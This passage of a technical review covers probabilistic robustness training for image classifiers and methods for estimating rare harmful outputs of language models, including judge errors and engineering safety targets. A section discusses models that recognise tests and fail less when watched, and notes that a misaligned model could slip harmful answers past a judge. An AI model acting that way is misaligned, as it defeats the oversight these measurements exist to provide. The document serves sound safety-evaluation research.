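| $L^q$ loss, $q=2$ | 0.59 |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 1.0 |
| Loss exceeded by at most 5% of perturbations | 1.0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.8 |
| $L^q$ loss, $q=10$ | 3.2 |
| Tilted loss, $t=10$ | 4.5 |
| Maximum | 5.0 |

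If the worst 1% had a loss of 500 instead of 5, the loss exceeded by at most 5% of perturbations would still be 1, but CVaR would rise to about 101. CVaR training can therefore mainly reduce the loss on rare failures that the definition of probabilistic robustness allows.

### Training with conditional value at risk

The algorithm of Robey and colleagues uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_\tau\left\{\tau+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\tau,0)\big]\right\}.$$

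A small increase in the threshold $\tau$ raises the first term and lowers the second in proportion to the share of losses above $\tau$. The two effects balance when that share is $\rho$. In the example, $\tau=1$ gives $1+0.01\times4/0.05=1.8$.

The program keeps one threshold per image and works through the training set in batches:

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image in the batch and compute the loss on each.
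2. For each image, find the share of losses at or above its threshold. Raise the threshold if this share is larger than $\rho$, and lower it if the share is smaller.
3. Repeat the first two steps a set number of times with new perturbations.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the average amount by which losses exceed their thresholds. Perturbations with losses below the threshold have no effect on this step.

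When $\rho=1$, the objective is the average loss over perturbations, so noise training is a special case. For any network, finding the threshold is a convex problem in one variable, whereas adversarial training requires a non-convex search over all pixels.

Random draws rarely include the worst perturbations, though. The original setup used 20 draws per image, so if $\rho$ is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1%. Robey and colleagues chose the training value of $\rho$ by cross-validation, so it may differ from the tolerance used in the test.

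### The 2022 results

Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with uniform noise at $r=8/255$:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| $L^q$ loss | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
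| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

CVaR training had the highest ProbAcc and barely reduced clean accuracy. The paper reports that it beat every other method by more than six percentage points, but its lead over DALE, an adversarial training method from 2021, was 5.65 points. The CVaR-trained network had almost no protection against an attacker, which is possible because the inputs that make it fail can be rare and still be very close to an image.

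The advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ProbAcc(0.01) was 91.74% with CVaR, 89.92% with noise training and 83.82% with standard adversarial training. On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, CVaR scored 98.54% and adversarial training scored 98.34%.

### A larger benchmark

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. They concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 include the following, again with $r$ close to 8/255:

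| Training method | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Generalisation gap | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 0% | 6.24 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 0% | 4.83 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 0% | 3.90 | 61 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 46.34% | 11.40 | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 98.22% | 48.99% | 10.29 | 25 |
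| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 44.77% | 7.28 | 27 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that combines the ordinary loss with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images. KL-PGD, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues added themselves, searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, then trains the network on it with the ordinary loss.

Each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, so noise training took about five minutes, adversarial training 50 minutes and CVaR training an hour and 40 minutes. Robey and colleagues had said that CVaR training needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but a rough count of the work fits the newer timings better. CVaR training processes at least 20 perturbed copies of each image, while adversarial training with a ten-step attack processes about 11, including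 one for the weight update.

The generalisation gap is the average share of perturbations classified correctly on training images minus the same share on test images, in percentage points. It mainly reflects that the network classifies far more training images than test images correctly, and it measures little of the effect of noise. The averages must include misclassified images, because the adversarially trained network kept 99.63% of perturbations harmless on the test images it classified correctly, and adding the gap of 11.40 points would give an impossible 111% on training images.

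Zhang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why CVaR training has a smaller gap. They claim that the CVaR objective, unlike the maximum in adversarial training, is smooth whenever the underlying loss is. This is not true in general. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and a loss of $2+\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ uniform between −1 and 1. The loss is smooth in $\theta$, but its average over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations is $2+(1-\rho)|\theta|$, which has a corner at $\theta=0$. The argument holds for plain noise training, because an average of smooth functions is smooth.

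### Which images to count

Robey and colleagues report the share of all test images that pass, while the benchmark reports the share among only those images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed this difference in the earlier code and treated it as an inconsistency to correct.

Multiplying the benchmark's figures by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all images. Dividing the 2022 figures by clean accuracy converts them the other way. Both conversions are approximate, because a network can misclassify a clean image and still get nearly all its noisy copies right. The ≈ sign marks the recomputed values of ProbAcc(0.01):

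| Experiment and training method | Share of all images | Share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, ordinary | 79.2% | ≈83.9% |
| 2022, noise | 79.2% | ≈84.1% |
| 2022, CVaR | 88.6% | ≈94.4% |
| 2022, adversarial | 82.3% | ≈97.6% |
| PRBench, ordinary | ≈85.2% | 89.8% |
| PRBench, uniform noise | ≈89.4% | 94.9% |
| PRBench, CVaR | ≈83.2% | 92.6% |
| PRBench, adversarial | ≈82.2% | 98.0% |
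| PRBench, KL-PGD | ≈85.9% | 98.1% |

In both experiments, CVaR ranks above standard adversarial training when all images are counted, but below it when only correctly classified images are. In the benchmark, counting all images puts even ordinary training ahead of standard adversarial training.

The way of counting does not explain every difference between the 2022 results and the benchmark. KL-PGD and noise training both beat CVaR in the benchmark on either count. Noise training had no effect in 2022 but raised ProbAcc by four or five points in the benchmark. The 2022 CVaR network had an adversarial accuracy of 0.71%, while the benchmark's reached 41.79% under a ten-step attack and had lower clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues had found that a smaller $\rho$ in training raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so different settings may be the reason. However, AutoAttack found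 a failure for every image, so the 41.79% does not reflect real protection.

Leaving out images that the network misclassifies without noise can be reasonable, because noise did not cause those errors. Someone who already knows the clean accuracy may want to know how much further noise will reduce it, and a single combined figure does not show this.

But the restricted count is a poor basis for ranking networks. A network that labels every image "cat" classifies 10% of CIFAR-10 correctly and scores 100%, because noise never changes its output. In a more realistic case, a network with 84% clean accuracy is scored on fewer images than one with 94%, and the excluded images are probably the harder ones. A fair comparison of sensitivity to noise would use only images that both networks classify correctly, which requires results for individual images.

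Zhang, Wang and colleagues' benchmark excludes misclassified images from the calculation. They justify this choice with an earlier paper's statement that a misclassified input should have a robustness of zero, but that statement supports counting such images as failures. Counting them as failures, as Bungert and colleagues' corrected definition does, gives exactly the product of clean accuracy and the benchmark's ProbAcc. This product is the most relevant of the three figures for someone who needs correct answers from the network on noisy images.

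### Stronger noise and larger networks

The ranking also depends on the strength of the noise. The next table gives the approximate share of all noisy test images that each ResNet-18 classifies correctly, calculated as clean accuracy times the benchmark's average share of harmless perturbations. All the networks were trained with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training method | $r=0.03$ | $r=0.08$ | $r=0.10$ | $r=0.12$ |
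|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At the training radius, noise training beats standard adversarial training by about ten points. At four times that radius, KL-PGD does best in the table, and standard adversarial training does much better than CVaR and uniform noise. Training with Gaussian noise works better than training with uniform noise even when the test noise is uniform, probably because the benchmark's Gaussian noise is stronger at the same nominal radius. The evidence for this is that the ordinary network also does worse under Gaussian noise.

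The advantage of noise training is clearer for large pretrained networks. ViT-Large, an image transformer with 307 million parameters, correctly classified 98.04% of clean CIFAR-10 images after noise training and 87.85% after adversarial training. Among those correctly classified images, ProbAcc(0.01) was 97.93% and 98.46%, respectively, so about 96.0% and 86.5% of all images were both correctly classified and met the ProbAcc(0.01) criterion. Noise training took 82 seconds per epoch, and adversarial training took 950.

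Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training brings probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. That conclusion is fair for a user who also needs protection from attackers. For a user who expects only mild random noise, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about ten points and, with ViT-Large, takes more than eleven times as long.

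### Searching for the widest failing region

Adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, which may be a narrow peak that random noise almost never hits. Zhao argued that training for probabilistic robustness should look for the widest peak instead. The proposed search looks for the failing perturbation surrounded by the largest ball of other failures:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ k\qquad\text{such that every input within distance } k \text{ of } x+\delta \text{ fails}.$$

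In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method called AT-PR. It runs projected gradient descent from several random starting points, estimates how far each failure it finds is from the decision boundary, and trains on the farthest one.

The size of the widest ball of failures is only a rough guide to the share of perturbations that fail. Suppose the boundary is flat and 1% of perturbations in a Euclidean ball with 3,072 dimensions fail. The boundary is then at distance $0.042r$ from the ball's centre, and the largest ball of failures centred on an allowed perturbation has radius $0.958r$. Its volume is about $10^{-57}$ times that of the perturbation ball, so it contains practically none of the failing 1%. Training on the centre of this smaller ball may still help by moving the whole boundary, but the formula does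 not guarantee this.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 38 networks and reported that AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than other adversarial training did, with less harm to generalisation. Later results from overlapping groups of authors are less favourable. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, AT-PR reached a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.24%, compared with 98.01% for standard adversarial training, and a clean accuracy of 86.35%, compared with 83.83%. However, its generalisation gap was slightly larger, at 11.69 points, and each epoch took 160 seconds instead of 30. KL-PGD had higher clean accuracy than AT-PR and nearly the same ProbAcc, in about a sixth of the time.

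### Giving extreme failures less weight

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a paper from September 2026, start from a bound on the violation probability. If a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$. By Markov's inequality,

$$p(x)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\ln 2}.$$

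The bound uses the divergence between two distributions, one concentrated near the original image and the other where the loss is high. The terms that depend on the network reduce to the average loss under Gaussian noise, so minimising the bound exactly would be the same as ordinary training with Gaussian noise.

Unlike noise training, the practical method, PAT, searches for damaging perturbations. For each image, it starts from pure random noise and takes 100 steps, each of which adds a little noise and then moves towards a higher loss and a smaller distance from the original. It then trains on the resulting images, with weights proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$. In theory, a large $\beta$ would cancel the bias towards damaging perturbations. But with one perturbation per image, it would also remove most hard images from the training, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir set $\beta$ to 0.001.

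They compared PAT with earlier methods using ResNet-18. The middle columns give the average share of harmless perturbations at two noise scales, and the last column gives accuracy under a 20-step attack at $r=8/255$:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | CIFAR-100, 0.1 | CIFAR-100, 0.2 | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 95.26% | 77.03% | 89.27% | 46.90% | 45.80% |
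| TRADES | 94.33% | 77.33% | 89.07% | 56.24% | 48.78% |
| AT-PR | 95.25% | 78.22% | 89.09% | 47.64% | 40.58% |
| PAT | 95.53% | 80.62% | 90.77% | 59.78% | 32.53% |

PAT does best under both levels of noise but has the lowest accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 82.44%, so these shares must also leave out misclassified images. Multiplying these shares by clean accuracy leaves PAT first at a scale of 0.2, with about 66.5%. At 0.1, PAT has 78.8%, slightly below the 79.4% for clean logit pairing, another adversarial training method.

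The noise scales favour PAT because even the smallest is more than three times the radius used to train the other methods, whereas PAT's search has no fixed radius. The comparison also omits noise training, which the theory supports most directly. An epoch took about seven minutes on one graphics processor, and a full run took nearly 12 hours.

The weighting probably causes little of the gain. With $\beta=0.001$, a loss of 10 lowers an image's weight by only 1%, even though a loss that high means the network gives the true class a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Removing the weights reduced the share of harmless perturbations from 67.12% to 63.98% in one CIFAR-100 test at scale 0.2, but increased it from 59.78% to 59.83% in another.

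Adding the same weights to a single-step form of adversarial training changed one CIFAR-10 network's result from 21.04% to 74.40%. A weight change of around 1% is unlikely to cause this directly. A more plausible explanation is that single-step training is known to collapse suddenly in some runs and not in others. Each setting has only one published figure, so the size of such chance differences is unknown.

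### Small images and independent noise

Five of the benchmark's seven datasets have images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and a sixth has 64-by-64 images. The seventh, a selection of 50 ImageNet classes, has 224-by-224 images, but the benchmark used only one architecture on it. PAT's experiments used only 32-by-32 images. The rankings may not carry over to the high-resolution images that many cameras produce.

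The range of noise tested is even narrower. The benchmark used uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, which all change each pixel independently, and Robey and colleagues used only uniform noise. None of these experiments shows which training method works best for motion blur, compression or changes in lighting. The distributions learned by Wang, Zhang and colleagues also showed that noise can be much more harmful without being larger.

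Adversarial training has an advantage when disturbances are limited in size but their kind is unknown. In the benchmark, AutoAttack found no failure within the radius for 46% of CIFAR-10 images after standard adversarial training, which suggests that small disturbances of any kind would leave most of those predictions unchanged. After noise or CVaR training, AutoAttack found a failure for every image, so the high scores of these two methods depend on real disturbances resembling the test noise.

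Failures rarer than about 1% also remain largely unmeasured. The benchmark and the PAT experiments drew 100 perturbations per image, and an image passes the ProbAcc(0.01) test if at most one of them causes a failure. An image with a violation probability of 2%, twice the tolerance, has a 40% chance of passing. If none of the 100 draws fails, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below about 3%.

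## Tests of generative models: measuring rare failures

A classifier's failure is easy to recognise because the predicted class either changes or stays the same. Programs that write text or draw pictures have no single right output. Thousands of pictures could suit the caption "a white dog plays with a red ball", for example. Most generators also pick an output at random, so the picture can change even when the caption does not. A tester therefore needs a way to decide which outputs count as failures, such as a human judge, a list of forbidden words or another neural network.

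For a prompt $x$, let $J(y)=1$ if the judge counts the output $y$ as a failure. The violation probability is then

$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim f(x)}\big[J(y)=1\big],$$

where the randomness comes from the model itself instead of from a perturbation. Many tests look only at the output that the model finds most likely, and Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that this gives an inaccurate picture of what a model can produce.

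The tester can also vary the prompt, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Changing one letter can change the meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell", while a complete rewording can preserve it. LLMCert-B, a method from Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, needs no distance measure because its user specifies a distribution of prompts, such as questions that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The method then bounds the probability of an unbiased response. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, use the same approach to bound the probability of catastrophic responses in whole conversations.

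### Typing errors in image prompts

In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how typing errors affect Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Their program misspells 10% or 20% of the words in a caption by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing letters, or by substituting a character from a neighbouring key. It keeps a misspelled caption only if CLIP's text encoder places it close to the original. They define robustness as the probability that a random misspelling leaves the distribution of generated images unchanged.

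To check one misspelling, the program generates images from the original and misspelled captions and uses CLIP to score how well each image matches the original. The misspelling counts as harmful if its images score significantly lower. This test misses any change that does not affect the match. It also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that nothing changed. Almost any misspelling will shift the distribution slightly, and a test with more images can detect smaller shifts, so the measured robustness depends partly on the number of images.

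Generating images is slow, so the program has two stopping rules. For each misspelling, it compares the scores at up to five stages and stops once a difference is clear or has become unlikely. In one experiment, 347 of 400 misspellings were harmless, and the program settled 246 of those at the first stage. It uses the same margin as PRoA to decide when to stop testing more misspellings.

The reported savings from the second rule do not fit the printed formula. Zhang and colleagues report reaching a target of 80% after 70 to 100 misspellings. But after 100, the margin is above 0.20 at any confidence level, so even if all 100 were harmless, the test would establish slightly less than 80%. At 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 146 misspellings if all are harmless, or about 1,300 if 87% are. The comparisons between systems depend less on this margin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was more robust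 than version 1.4, and running a spelling checker on the caption first generally helped.

### The chance of a harmful answer to one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. All possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, where an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

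The paper compares its method with plain sampling and Clopper–Pearson limits. In four experiments on two models, with about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, sampling found no harmful answers. The lower limit was therefore zero, and the 95% upper limit was between 3.8% and 28.4%. These upper limits correspond to samples of only about 11 to 95 complete answers, so a larger sample could have lowered them considerably.

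The tree search extends the most promising partial answers first, favouring those that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. When the judge flags a partial answer, the program adds that branch's probability to a total and stops extending it. Counting the whole branch is valid only if every continuation of the flagged text is also harmful. In that case the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because flagged branches never overlap. A poor scoring rule makes the search find less of that probability, but the bound still holds.

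Suppose a model starts an answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 times and then continues with a particular flagged phrase one time in five. Finding that sequence proves that the model produces flagged answers at least 0.02% of the time. A sample of 1,000 random answers would have an 82% chance of missing the sequence.

With the same token budget as sampling, the search found lower bounds of up to $1.3\times10^{-6}$. In one experiment, no bound exceeded about $3\times10^{-14}$, and two settings gave zero. A bound of $10^{-14}$ proves that a harmful answer is possible, but the true probability could be that small or much larger.

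The method can therefore prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that failures are rare. In principle, the tree also gives an upper bound on the failure probability, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the harmless answers found so far, but this bound falls very slowly for long answers. If the most likely token had probability 0.9 at each of 128 steps, the most likely complete answer would have a probability of only $1.4\times10^{-6}$. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also searches the tree and keeps sound bounds at every step.

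Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate $p(x)$ by importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model, $q$, that gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{f(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,J(y_i).$$

If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth.

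They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, its answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling came close to the estimates from 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

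That comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure. This would exclude about 90% of requests with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The rest would have a sampled estimate of at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. Some published importance-sampling estimates are as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, and no sampled result exists to check them against.

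For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from $1.3\times10^{-7}$ to 28% under the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, none of which was designed as an attack. A low violation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low probability for other wordings of the same question.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) instead predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. Their method gives a calibrated lower bound on that number, even though many prompts produce no unsafe answer within the sampling budget.

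### Rare outputs across many prompts

Estimates of probabilities too small to measure by sampling are hard to check because the true probability is usually unknown. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore used transformers with one, two or four layers, small enough to run billions of times. They asked how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The model always outputs its most likely token, so only the prompt is random.

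They used eight prompt distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and random English words. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times. The reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

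Two of the methods use importance sampling. They shift the prompt distribution towards tokens that raise the target token's score, and reweight the results. One changes the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the target. Quadratic logit decomposition, an extrapolation method, can do without them:

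1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the final activations, the list of numbers from which the model computes its token scores.
2. Split each list into a part along one direction that favours the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations.
4. Report the share of these that would make the target the likeliest token.

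Suppose the target appears only when both pieces have unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A run of 65,536 prompts will probably contain no case where both are unusual, but the 4.3 billion combinations will contain about 43. The estimate is reliable only if the two pieces vary independently, and it will be too low if unusual values tend to occur together.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score was barely better than always guessing the same number. The position-by-position version of importance sampling did better on smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on larger ones.

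Wu and Hilton still see reasons to use extrapolation. For example, if a program outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives one particular hash is infeasible. But the output looks random, and treating it as random makes the probability of that hash easy to estimate.

The ranking also depends on how one scores errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

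$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. In the original comparison, each method's estimates were rescaled with a curve fitted to the true probabilities to avoid infinite losses. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero.

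Without rescaling, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also applied multi-level splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. Their method matched or beat all the others when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and a poor fit in the tails caused some severe underestimates.

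All these results concern single tokens and artificial prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to the complete answers of 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their weights. The method turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt with the help of a separate language model, then scores the answer by its length or repetitiveness. It can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimate depends on which separate model is used, and Eshra and colleagues say that it does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in use.

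### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A test with 1,000 prompts is unlikely to include the most dangerous of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous that prompt will be. They measure $p(x)$ for every test prompt, convert it to the score

$$\psi=-\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for many distributions, though not for all.

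For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a violation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line in $\psi$ means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Violation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

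The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%. A threefold change in one measurement changes the forecast almost sixfold.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when using 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

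The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts' average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether any prompt's violation probability would exceed one half.

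In every experiment, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may adapt their requests to the model or find new uses for it. The follow-up by Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates and also predicted the worst case accurately. However, they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so nearly every deployment prompt was a paraphrase of one in the test. This makes the forecast easier than it would be for new requests.

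### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge detects a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $w$ of harmless answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$s\,p+w\,(1-p).$$

For common failures, a few false alarms hardly matter. For rare ones, they can account for almost the entire estimate. With $s=90\%$ and $w=0.01\%$:

| True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
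|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% |
| 0.01% | 0.019% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0101% |

More samples cannot correct this error. They only make the measured rate more precise.

False alarms matter even more when a single flagged answer decides the result. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never fails still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 answers per request, so their 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's false-alarm rate. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests, which would be unlikely if it wrongly flagged much more than 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. This reduces the concern somewhat, but the judge may make more mistakes on another model's style of writing.

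In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of keywords as the judge. This list also flags answers that mention a keyword in a warning. Their lower bound is therefore certain only for failures as the judge defines them, and a search for flagged answers will find wrongly flagged answers along with real failures.

People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers, which are few when failures are rare. Missed failures are much harder to correct because they are hidden among all the answers that the judge passed. If people read 3,000 of those and find nothing harmful, they can conclude from the zero-failure rule, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.1% of the passed answers are harmful. To support a claim of one failure in a million, they would need to read about 3 million answers or have independent evidence that the judge misses almost nothing.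 Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge does not detect.

### When a model can recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of the prompts it treats as real use. The test will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. If it recognises 99.9% of test prompts, the measured rate is a thousandth of the real one. A confidence limit does not account for this error, because it covers only random sampling error.

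Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. The test would then include inputs that the model could not distinguish from real use, because they would be identical to real inputs. These inputs might be extremely rare in the distribution, so testing would require estimating very small probabilities. Known answers for checking the existing estimation methods are available only for small models.

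Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They write that most tests before release are unrepresentative and generally recognisable as tests. To make their prompts look like real use, they take the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and let the new model write the next response.

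According to the blog article *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several versions of GPT-5. The predicted rates of undesired behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and at worst by a factor of about ten. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

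These comparisons with actual use are stronger evidence than agreement between two tests, but they cover only behaviours common enough to count. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from one model and none had contained a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2 in a million. Replayed conversations also contain what people asked an earlier model, so they cannot show how users will respond to the new model's answers or what they will ask once they discover what it can do.

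## Safety claims: what an averaged guarantee can and cannot support

Engineers who build emergency shutdowns and aircraft controls have long stated their safety targets as probabilities, so accepting a small share of failures is normal in their work. But these targets apply to a whole system in use, while a violation probability describes one network under one distribution. Using a violation probability to support a system's safety target takes several further steps, and each needs its own evidence.

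### Targets per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four integrity levels. A system that acts only when needed has a target per demand, and one that works continuously has a target per hour:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
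| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

For large aircraft, the usual limit for a failure that would cause a crash is one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to the aircraft function as a whole. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets no failure rate for software, although Zhao lists it among the sources of such limits. It sets how rigorously a company must develop and test the software, depending on the harm a fault could do.

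For a new kind of system, someone must first decide how safe is safe enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles from existing regulation. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and British rules require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. For driverless cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated vehicles set an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. At 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the US rate in 2013.

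### Weighting failures by how often each input occurs

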